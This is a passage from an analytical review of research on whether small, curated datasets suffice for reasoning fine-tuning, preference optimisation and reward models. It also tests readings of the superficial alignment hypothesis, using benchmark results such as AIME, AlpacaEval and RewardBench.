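Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy on hard problems levels off at about 65%, but that figure comes from a single model, OpenThinker2. Their own models stopped improving at around 50%, and OpenThinker, trained on 114,000 examples, scored 47.9%. The hard tier has only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points, and it's difficult to say where accuracy levels off. Models that also used reinforcement learning or could run Python code scored between 71% and 78%, so the limit applies only to models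 trained just to imitate solutions.

The curve's scores for the smallest datasets are probably too low, because every model went through its data five times in batches of 32. That gives 100 examples only about 16 updates, compared with about 156 for 1,000. The model trained on 100 examples did worse than the model it started from, much like the undertrained models in Moon and colleagues' experiments. Ye and colleagues went through their data 15 times and got 57.5% on AIME from 400 examples.

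More examples also kept improving LIMO's AIME score, which rose from 57.5% with 400 examples to 63.3% with 800, 64.2% with 1,200 and 69.6% with 2,000. LIMO describes this as diminishing returns beyond 800, but the gain per doubling fell only from 5.8 points to about 4.8, even though the later examples ranked lower on its quality formula. On MATH500, going from 800 to 2,000 examples added almost nothing, since the model trained on 800 already scored 95.6%.

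Why would hard problems need more data? Sun and colleagues point to the number of steps. If a solution needs several steps and the model gets step $i$ right with probability $s_i$, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

$$s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_k.$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem only 59% of the time. The researchers split one hard geometry problem into four questions and asked each one eight times. The s1.1 model got the first two right every time, the third 87.5% of the time and the last 37.5%. Multiplying these gives 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the whole problem. QwQ-32B, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, got the last question right 87.5% of the time.

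The small-data models could solve many of these problems, but only some of the time. LIMO got nearly 88% of all AIME problems right at least once in eight attempts, against 90% for R1, although its average score was 25 points lower than R1's. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, given the range of possible answers. The pattern fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more data kept reducing reasoning errors.

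The gains from small datasets nearly disappear on much harder questions. On the exact-answer math questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 5.6%, LIMO 7.6%, s1.1 5.2% and OpenThinker 9.6%.

None of the models that Sun and colleagues trained could reliably solve the four extremely hard AIME problems. One asks for the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones were. R1 kept using a method that required too much calculation, and found the answer only when the researchers told it how to split the problem into cases. In April 2025, Sun and colleagues took such failures as signs of fundamental limitations, but later models have overcome them. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) left five open models out of one experiment because they could already solve nearly all the problems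 in their math benchmarks, which included AIME 2024 and 2025. A model that failed four of 30 problems would score at most 87%, well below the best current models' AIME scores.

### Curated or merely long?

Training on Sun and colleagues' thousand randomly chosen problems gave an average of 55.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.3% for s1.1 and 53.8% for LIMO. The training recipes differed a little, but there is no sign that careful curation helped. The researchers then gave curation an unfair advantage by choosing the thousand training problems most similar to the medium and hard AIME problems. This raised the average only to 56.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over four runs. In a related test, matching the training problems to the hard tier alone raised accuracy on that tier by about five points, while doubling the random set raised it by ten.

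Choosing a thousand problems *unlike* those on the test did lower the score, to 49.6%. The "random" set was also selective, since Sun and colleagues had removed incorrect solutions and used the longest of the rest for these comparisons. Their results therefore show that simply taking long, correct solutions from R1 does about as well as the elaborate filtering behind LIMO and s1. Zhao and colleagues had found much the same for general assistants.

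This helps explain why the random thousand did so badly in the s1 paper. They came from a pool that still contained many easy questions, with solutions by Gemini, and nobody had selected them for length. Difficulty does seem to matter. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems, and the model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 points more than the model trained on the easiest set. But harder problems also have longer solutions, and problems from earlier AIME contests closely resemble the test.

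### What did the starting model already know?

Ye and colleagues hypothesize that 800 examples suffice only if the model already has the relevant knowledge. They tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same data. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.3% and 95.6% for the model based on Qwen2.5. Size also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%.

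Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining, especially in math and code. That is plausible, but the models' developers had already post-trained both as assistants, which could account for part of the difference. LIMA, by contrast, started from a base model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still takes the s1 result to mean that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. The experiment can't establish this, because some of the ability may have come from Qwen's post-training.

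The starting model, Qwen2.5, may also have been trained on the test problems. Both groups removed problems from their own training sets if the wording overlapped with their benchmarks, but this couldn't remove anything from Qwen2.5's earlier training data. AIME 2024 took place at the start of that year, months before Qwen2.5 came out. The model's developers released its weights without its training data, so outsiders can't search that data for the problems.

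AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. On it, s1.1 scored 50.0% and the first LIMO model scored 44.6%, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). Both models scored lower than on AIME 2024, but R1 also fell, from 79.8% to 70.0%, so the 2025 problems may have been harder. In the ten-run tests of 7-billion-parameter models, s1.1's gain over its starting model was larger on AIME 2025 (13.7 points) than on AIME 2024 (6.7), so memorized problems can't explain most of the improvement from small datasets. The original s1's result is more doubtful because its score without budget forcing fell from 50.0% to 26.7%, although some of that drop could be chance, since each year's test has only 30 problems.

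A related claim about reinforcement learning held up less well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. LIMR (2025) selected 1,389 of 8,523 problems, choosing those the model learned at about the same pace as it improved overall. It reported a score of 32.5% on AIME 2024, higher than when the model trained on all the problems or on a random selection. Hochlehnert and colleagues got nearly the same score, 30.7%, against 20.7% for the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, where LIMR scored 7.8% and the starting model 8.7%.

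Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The starting model, before any of LIMR's training, also scored less than half as well on the 2025 contest as on the 2024 one. It may have been exposed to the 2024 problems earlier, or the 2025 problems may have happened to suit it less. LIMR improved on the starting model in other tests, including MATH500, where the score rose from 64.3% to 76.5%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%.

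### Recovering from a wrong turn

Even a large set of math problems tests only whether a model can reason well without interruption. In practice, a tool's output or a person's correction may interrupt its reasoning. Li and Goyal tested whether 15 open models could recover from a misleading interruption. They took problems that a model had already solved, cut off its reasoning partway through and inserted the beginning of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then had to notice the change and return to the original question.

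The 15 models recovered 74.9% of the time on average on math problems that all of them could solve in eight out of eight attempts. LIMO-32B came last, at 29.3%. R1-Distill has the same number of parameters and a similar origin but was trained on 800,000 examples, and it recovered 69.8% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller and generally weaker model, recovered 98.4% of the time. LIMO averaged 67.3% on the ordinary benchmarks, five points below R1-Distill, so the difference in recovery would have been hard to predict from those scores.

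The size of LIMO's dataset didn't necessarily cause this weakness. The second-worst model, AM-Thinking-32B, was trained on 2.84 million examples and had the best benchmark average. Li and Goyal also found that models learn the weakness from the model that wrote their training solutions, even if every solution is correct.

To isolate the effect of size, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model separately on about 8,000 examples and on two small sets, the LIMO data and 600 other difficult problems with long solutions. The models with small training sets weren't consistently worse at recovering, but their ability to recover varied greatly between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. The models with larger training sets varied much less. A developer who picked a small-data checkpoint by its math score alone therefore couldn't tell how well it would recover.

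## Do small preference datasets hold up on wider tests?

Most of the small datasets discussed so far contain one response per prompt. Developers use preference data to train either an assistant directly, usually with DPO, or a reward model. Researchers have reported strong results from a few thousand preference pairs for both uses, but they tested the assistants mostly with model judges and the reward models on pairs with known labels.

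### Keeping the clearest pairs

Preference labels are often wrong or arbitrary, especially when the two responses are about equally good. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that this noise weakens what a model learns from DPO. They propose keeping pairs with a large reward margin, where the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, because those labels are less likely to be wrong.

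Their method, BeeS, measures the margin in two ways. The external margin is the difference between the scores an existing reward model gives the two responses. For the implicit margin, the researchers train a small language model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then measure how much more this training raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The two margins are only weakly related, and neither was reliable alone. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, training on 2,000 pairs selected by implicit margin led to a win rate of 31%, compared with 47% for random pairs.

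BeeS cuts off extreme margins, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and treats the results $p_1$ and $p_2$ as probabilities that the label is right. It then ranks pairs by

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, $P$ is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, $P$ is 0.5, because the low probability from one source cancels the high one from the other.

With 3,000 pairs chosen this way, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well on AlpacaEval 2.0, the version with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, as it did with a full dataset 20 times larger. Deng and colleagues report more detail for subsets of 6,000. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs with scores from GPT-4, and a variant in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses. These are the length-controlled win rates:

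| Starting model and dataset | Random 6,000 | BeeS 6,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, Llama variant | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama variant | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The random subsets did worse than the full dataset in every row, so BeeS's advantage comes from its choice of pairs and not from the smaller size. BeeS leads random selection by 5 to 10 points but the full dataset by only 1 to 4, and chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between two such scores on 805 prompts. The lead also varied with the model, and was 8 points for Mistral-7B but 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B.

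The 3,000-pair result also depended on a training setting called $\beta$. For each pair, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m),$$

where $m$ is the implicit margin in the model being trained. Once $\beta m$ is large, the loss is close to zero and the model learns little more from that pair. The researchers lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which lets training widen each margin about ten times as far before the loss levels off.

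This is risky because DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses. In one run with Mistral-7B and 6,000 pairs, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, while that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The gap grew from 200 to 3,200, which is a success by DPO's measure, but the model became far less likely to write even the better response. Models trained this way answered most questions normally but sometimes wrote repeated or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval win rates dropped by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented the problem. The pairs in these failed runs were selected by a single margin, but the runs show that a method for getting more out of few pairs can easily go wrong.

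BeeS reduces training time but not the cost of collecting preferences, since someone must label all 60,000 pairs before it can choose among them.

GPT-4 judges all of the paper's tests, which consist of 400 Reddit posts to summarize, 400 prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, which are run against two different baselines. None of the tests has known answers or measures knowledge or reasoning. The closest thing to a safety test is the set of Anthropic dialogues, but there the judge picks the response that is "more helpful or harmless", so a helpful answer to a harmful request could win. The researchers didn't repeat their runs, saying that such experiments are "typically costly and relatively robust". In other studies, identical training recipes produced a range of scores, so the claim of robustness is hard to accept.

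### Keeping the closest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) took the opposite approach about six months after BeeS. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they keep the pairs with the *smallest* implicit margins, which they call reward gaps. They measure the gap using a Llama 3 model before and after DPO.

Their argument is based on the size of the updates. In DPO, the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. This factor is 0.5 when the gap $m$ between the two responses is zero, and 0.05 when $\beta m$ is 3. Pairs with a large positive gap therefore change the model little. But the factor keeps rising as the gap falls below zero, where the model scores the response labeled as worse above the other. Some of these pairs correct the model's mistakes, and others are mislabeled. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, lowest first,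 so pairs with negative gaps come first.

Deng and colleagues had tried almost the same thing, with poor results. After removing outliers, they trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins. The resulting model's win rate on the original AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs and 77% for pairs with margins near zero. Qi and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but their subset did slightly better than a random one. They selected a larger share of the data and measured the margins with a stronger model, which may have put fewer mislabeled pairs at the top of the ranking, but neither paper tests that explanation.

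The second paper also found only small gains from selecting data. Qi and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT and trained it with DPO on a selected tenth of each of four preference datasets. This raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 2.6% to 17.9–20.6%, compared with 16.6–19.6% for random tenths and 17.8–18.7% for the full datasets. The selected tenth beat the random one on all four datasets, but only by about a percentage point each time, so random tenths produced most of the improvement.

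The researchers tested these assistants only on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge, which did not cover knowledge, reasoning or safety. They did test reasoning and safety for reward models trained on the same selections, and the results were less favorable.

### What happens to knowledge and safety?

Feuer and colleagues tested three Llama-3-8B models on both kinds of benchmark, before and after DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The models had first gone through SFT on different datasets. The first three columns come from SOS-Bench, their collection of tests with known answers.

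| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points and its safety score rose by 5. World knowledge fell in all three models by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from noise. Someone who looked only at the Arena-Hard scores would miss both the loss of knowledge and a real gain in safety. After DPO, the Magpie model scored more than nine times as high on Arena-Hard as the Tulu model had before DPO, but lower on all three other measures.

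These runs used full-size preference data, so they aren't evidence that small sets fail. A selected subset might even do less damage, because it usually means fewer updates. But most of the BeeS results also come from UltraFeedback, and judged win rates alone can't rule out a similar loss. Other preference methods may also behave differently. Feuer and colleagues found that some, notably ORPO, did better than DPO here, though none improved on the starting model in every respect.

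Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, tracked benchmark accuracy and win rate during training. They compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, whose main term raises the probability of both responses but gives more weight to the preferred one. They trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on about 73,000 pairs for five epochs, with three values of $\beta$, and tested them after each epoch. Accuracy is the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The win rate is length-controlled, averaged over two judges, and measured against the same model before preference training, so 50% means no change.

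| Model and method | Most accurate version: accuracy | Its win rate | Most preferred version: accuracy | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, DPO | 47.7% | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama 1B, MMPO | 46.7% | 64.0% | 43.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 59.2% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama 8B, MMPO | 56.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% | 63.4% |

The most preferred version can't be more accurate than the most accurate one, so only the size of the loss is informative. For the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, choosing the version with the highest win rate over the most accurate one raised the win rate by half a point and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. For the smaller Llama model, the same choice lowered accuracy by 4 points. In a 360-million-parameter model, MMPO's most preferred version was only 0.05 points less accurate than its best, although a model that small scores not far above guessing,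 so its accuracy has little room to fall.

Najafi and Fyshe conclude that MMPO preserves general abilities better than DPO. But in their table, DPO is ahead on both measures at 8 billion parameters, which they suggest may be due to the memory-saving training method they had to use at that size. The effect of training time is more relevant to small datasets. After one epoch of MMPO, the 1-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 62% and had lost very little accuracy. If long training causes most of the accuracy loss, a small preference set might be the safer choice, as long as nobody compensates with many more epochs or a very low $\beta$. That would be a better argument for BeeS than a higher win rate, and a few benchmarks with known answers would be enough to check it.

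### Ten thousand pairs at the top of RewardBench

Reward models are easier to test because a benchmark can specify which response is better. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model passes the item if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing scores 50% on average. The items cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the overall score is the average of these four category scores.

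In June 2024, a reward model from NVIDIA took first place with 92.0%. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) reports that the model's training data had only 10,681 prompts with two responses each, about a tenth as many pairs as earlier datasets. Meta, by contrast, had disclosed more than a million comparisons for Llama 2.

The winning model also had 340 billion parameters, so the better evidence comes from a smaller one. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on several datasets:

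| Training data for Llama 3 70B | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 73.9% |
| The original HelpSteer | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2's lead of almost 15 points over HH-RLHF, a dataset about ten times larger, is far too big to be chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or curation, because HelpSteer2's responses mostly came from newer and stronger models, and the researchers tuned the learning rate on HelpSteer2 and reused it for the other datasets. The lead also disappears on an optional part of RewardBench that is drawn from older preference datasets and left out of the overall score, where HelpSteer2 scored 66.5% and HH-RLHF 68.8%.

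HelpSteer2 has few pairs, but they took a lot of work and contain detailed ratings. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and about 1,000 people worked on the project. The company and its contractor discarded roughly half of the annotations, including those of unreliable annotators. The reward model learned to predict all five ratings, which give it much more information than a label marking one response as better. LIMA's thousand examples also took more careful human work than their number suggests.

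A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), used 7,118 pairs of responses with human judgments of which was better and by how much. It combined two kinds of reward model to reach 94.1%, which was again in first place on October 1, 2024.

Qi and colleagues also used RewardBench to test 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on their selected tenths. They say that the selected data beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their published table shows 11 of 20, or 55%. The selected tenth beat the full dataset on safety for all four datasets and lost on reasoning for all four. With the Skywork preference data, the selected tenth scored 61.4% on reasoning, against 83.5% for the full dataset. Random selection also beat selecting the closest pairs on reasoning in three of the four datasets. AlpacaEval had shown no such weakness in the assistants trained on the same pairs. A 2026 revision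 of the paper added Anthropic's dialogues. Models trained on a selected tenth of them scored 70.5%, compared with 71.1% for the full dataset and 68.0% for a random tenth.

### Harder tests and more data

By late 2024, many reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench, and it was unclear whether its rankings were still informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used to train an assistant.

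*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. A reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. New categories cover factual errors, precise instructions and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

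The researchers also trained 120 reward models of their own. They compared 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI had curated from existing datasets with 270,000 pairs from Tülu 3, and with both together. These are the best results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training pairs | Average | Factuality | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 80,000 | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Tülu 3, 270,000 | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
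| Both, 350,000 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

The smaller dataset gave the higher average score on all five base models of about this size, but scores for detecting factual errors were 8 to 13 points lower. Training on both datasets gave the best average every time, and shrinking either one made the results worse. Curation can evidently make up for a threefold difference in size on average, but not in every skill. The 80,000 Skywork pairs also matter to BeeS, because its external margins come from a Skywork reward model, so part of the quality of its 3,000 pairs comes from a much larger preference dataset.

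Skywork AI then built a much larger dataset. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators first checked a set of labels, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. The researchers then trained a reward model on the growing dataset, looked for pairs similar to those it still got wrong, and had language models label them, with the human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds, they used reward models to filter the millions of remaining pairs automatically.

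The table compares the results with those of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, NVIDIA's model from the HelpSteer2 work. The last column shows the average score on five other reward-model tests in the same paper.

| Reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Under 11,000 | 93.9 | 76.7 | 66.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.2) | 80,000 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
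| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 93.7 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | 26 million | 90.3 | 68.3 | 73.6 |

On RewardBench, the first three models are nearly tied. Across the five other tests, the 8-billion-parameter model with 26 million pairs leads the 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model by more than 10 points, and even the 1.7-billion-parameter version is well ahead. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead is smaller on the two tests that Malik and colleagues list as having unseen prompts, at 1.5 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.4 on a test of human preferences, so some of the larger leads may come from training data that resembles the tests. But another model in the series, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table and more than 7 points above the NVIDIA model's.

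Models trained on the small datasets kept their rank against others of their own generation but not against models trained on much larger, carefully curated datasets. NVIDIA's model did well on RewardBench 2, the harder test, where its 10,000 pairs with detailed human ratings were about as effective as 350,000 ordinary ones. It scored 76.7, while a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all 350,000 of their pairs scored 76.1.

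Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in 2026, including for methods that need very few examples. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 RewardBench 2 cases to develop written guidance for model judges, then tests the judges on another 1,263.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good assistants, as long as they shared the assistant's origin and had been trained on prompts similar to those used in the reinforcement learning. The assistant was much worse when the reward model was trained only on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and the reinforcement learning used Tülu 3's prompts, even though those pairs had given the higher benchmark average.

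## Is alignment superficial in any testable sense?

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it a format. People who cite this hypothesis can mean at least three different things by it, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A few examples fix the style of a model's answers | Format and tone that keep improving long after the first few hundred examples |
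| Access | A few examples give access to abilities the base model already has | A trained model that solves problems the base model can't solve with any short prompt, light training or large number of attempts |
| Sufficiency | A few examples give all the performance that more data would give | Scores that keep rising with more data, even when researchers tune the training for each size |

Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, which fits the style reading. Reasoning errors kept falling after that, which counts heavily against the sufficiency reading in math. LIMO's accuracy on AIME also kept rising beyond 800 examples. The access reading is harder to test because someone has to define what it means for a model to have an ability it doesn't show. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this reading when they write that models improve their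 reasoning in post-training "or learn to apply it effectively".

### Three examples and no training

If a base model already has the abilities of an assistant, a good prompt might be enough to bring them out. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much alignment changes. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 prompts. At every position in a response, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic tokens, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals.

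This is good evidence about style but weaker evidence about ability. The chat model had written everything up to each position, so the base model never had to continue from its own mistakes. Two models can also agree on nearly every token and still differ a lot in accuracy.

Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions and three example exchanges. The example answers resemble ChatGPT's in style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a short summary. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated safety on another 200. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 against 4.67), while Llama-2-7B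 with URIAL scored slightly lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47).

GPT-4 assigned even the factuality scores without an answer key. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the open models, including those using URIAL, were weak at math and coding, and that such tasks may still require training.

A follow-up, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), tested URIAL on more models. It used MT-Bench, so GPT-4 was again the judge, but each question had a second turn.

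| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL scored about as well as the two assistants from the original paper but well below the others. Much of the gap came from the second turn, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and its assistant version scored 8.51. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. When the researchers extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its assistant version's 7.73. LIMA had also needed extra dialogues because its original examples were single exchanges.

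The three examples also contributed less than they seemed to. URIAL always picks the most probable token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. Showing the model the example answers without their questions worked almost as well as showing both, which suggests that the model was mainly picking up a style. But content mattered too, because when the researchers paired each question with an answer to a different question of the same type, the score fell below that of the model with no examples.

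Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. For Mistral, the two gave nearly identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, whereas fine-tuning kept improving up to 4,000. So even on a judged test of conversation, more data raised scores beyond what a handful of examples achieved.

### The length of the shortest program

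In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make the access reading precise. They ask how much information someone must add to a pretrained model before it can do a task well.

A task $T$ consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For grade-school math, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. Let $P$ be a computer program that can use a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$, given the model, is

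$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

or the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. The model's own weights don't count toward the length. Without the model, the program would have to contain everything needed to understand English and solve the problems, and would presumably be enormous. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

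Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers build programs and measure how well they perform. Each program is a short script plus either a prompt, a set of training examples, or an adapter (a small set of extra parameters). They compress the text using the model, so a token to which the model assigns probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten.

In this illustration, the script lengths are the researchers' own and everything else is invented:

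| Program contains | Script | Contents | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that compresses to 600 bits | 3,704 | 600 | 4,304 bits | 60% |
| 256 training examples at 200 bits each | 2,832 | 51,200 | 54,032 bits | 65% |
| An adapter with 100,000 16-bit parameters | 8,376 | 1,600,000 | 1,608,376 bits | 70% |

The complexity at a target of 65% is then *at most* 54,032 bits. If someone finds a 10,000-bit program that scores 66%, the bound falls to 10,000 bits.

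### What 151 kilobytes can do

The researchers tested grade-school math with GSM8K, instruction following with IFEval, and English-to-French translation by measuring overlap with reference translations. None of these tests uses a model judge. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%.

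The 545-byte program is shorter than the script for an adapter, so it must consist of a prompt or a handful of training examples. A program that small can't teach a model English and arithmetic, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. This is the best evidence for the access reading.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared two smaller models before training, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. After pretraining it was 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because the model already performed close to its best. Post-training also raised the best score of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

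Pretraining thus made good performance possible, and post-training made it easy to reach and improved it somewhat. But the post-training data for both models included material based on GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

For the pretrained SmolLM3, accuracy on GSM8K leveled off only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. This isn't strong evidence against superficiality, because a much shorter program almost certainly exists. It could contain the training data and repeat the fine-tuning instead of storing the resulting weights. By the researchers' figures, the data takes up about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes.

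### How accuracy can keep climbing

A short program can encode a large dataset. The 4 megabytes hold some 395,000 math problems, nearly 400 times as many examples as LIMA used, though even this dataset is tiny compared with Olmo3-7B's roughly 24 terabytes of pretraining data. The access reading can therefore be true even if a model keeps improving as the number of examples grows from 1,000 to 10,000 or 100,000. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves refute only the sufficiency reading. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that very high scores may need far more information.

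Critics rightly object that the definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score but sets no threshold for either, so supporters can count almost any fine-tuning as superficial. They can also object that finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't refute it, since a shorter program may exist.

Another problem is that the researchers measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. They also set no limit on how long the program runs, so in principle a short one could spend months teaching the model something new. A developer deciding whether to pay for 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs to know how much accuracy would improve, which can't be determined from the number of bits.

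*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters with SFT raised it to only 83%. The update is tiny, but finding it took three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each.

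The size of the gain is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2%, a baseline taken from earlier work, and the 13-parameter version scores 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may come from how the researchers prompted the untrained model or read its answers. This is a common problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including one that used a single training example, and found that most had substantially understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly.

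### Knowing and answering

Another way to test the access reading is to look inside the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to check whether that activity contained information missing from the model's answers.

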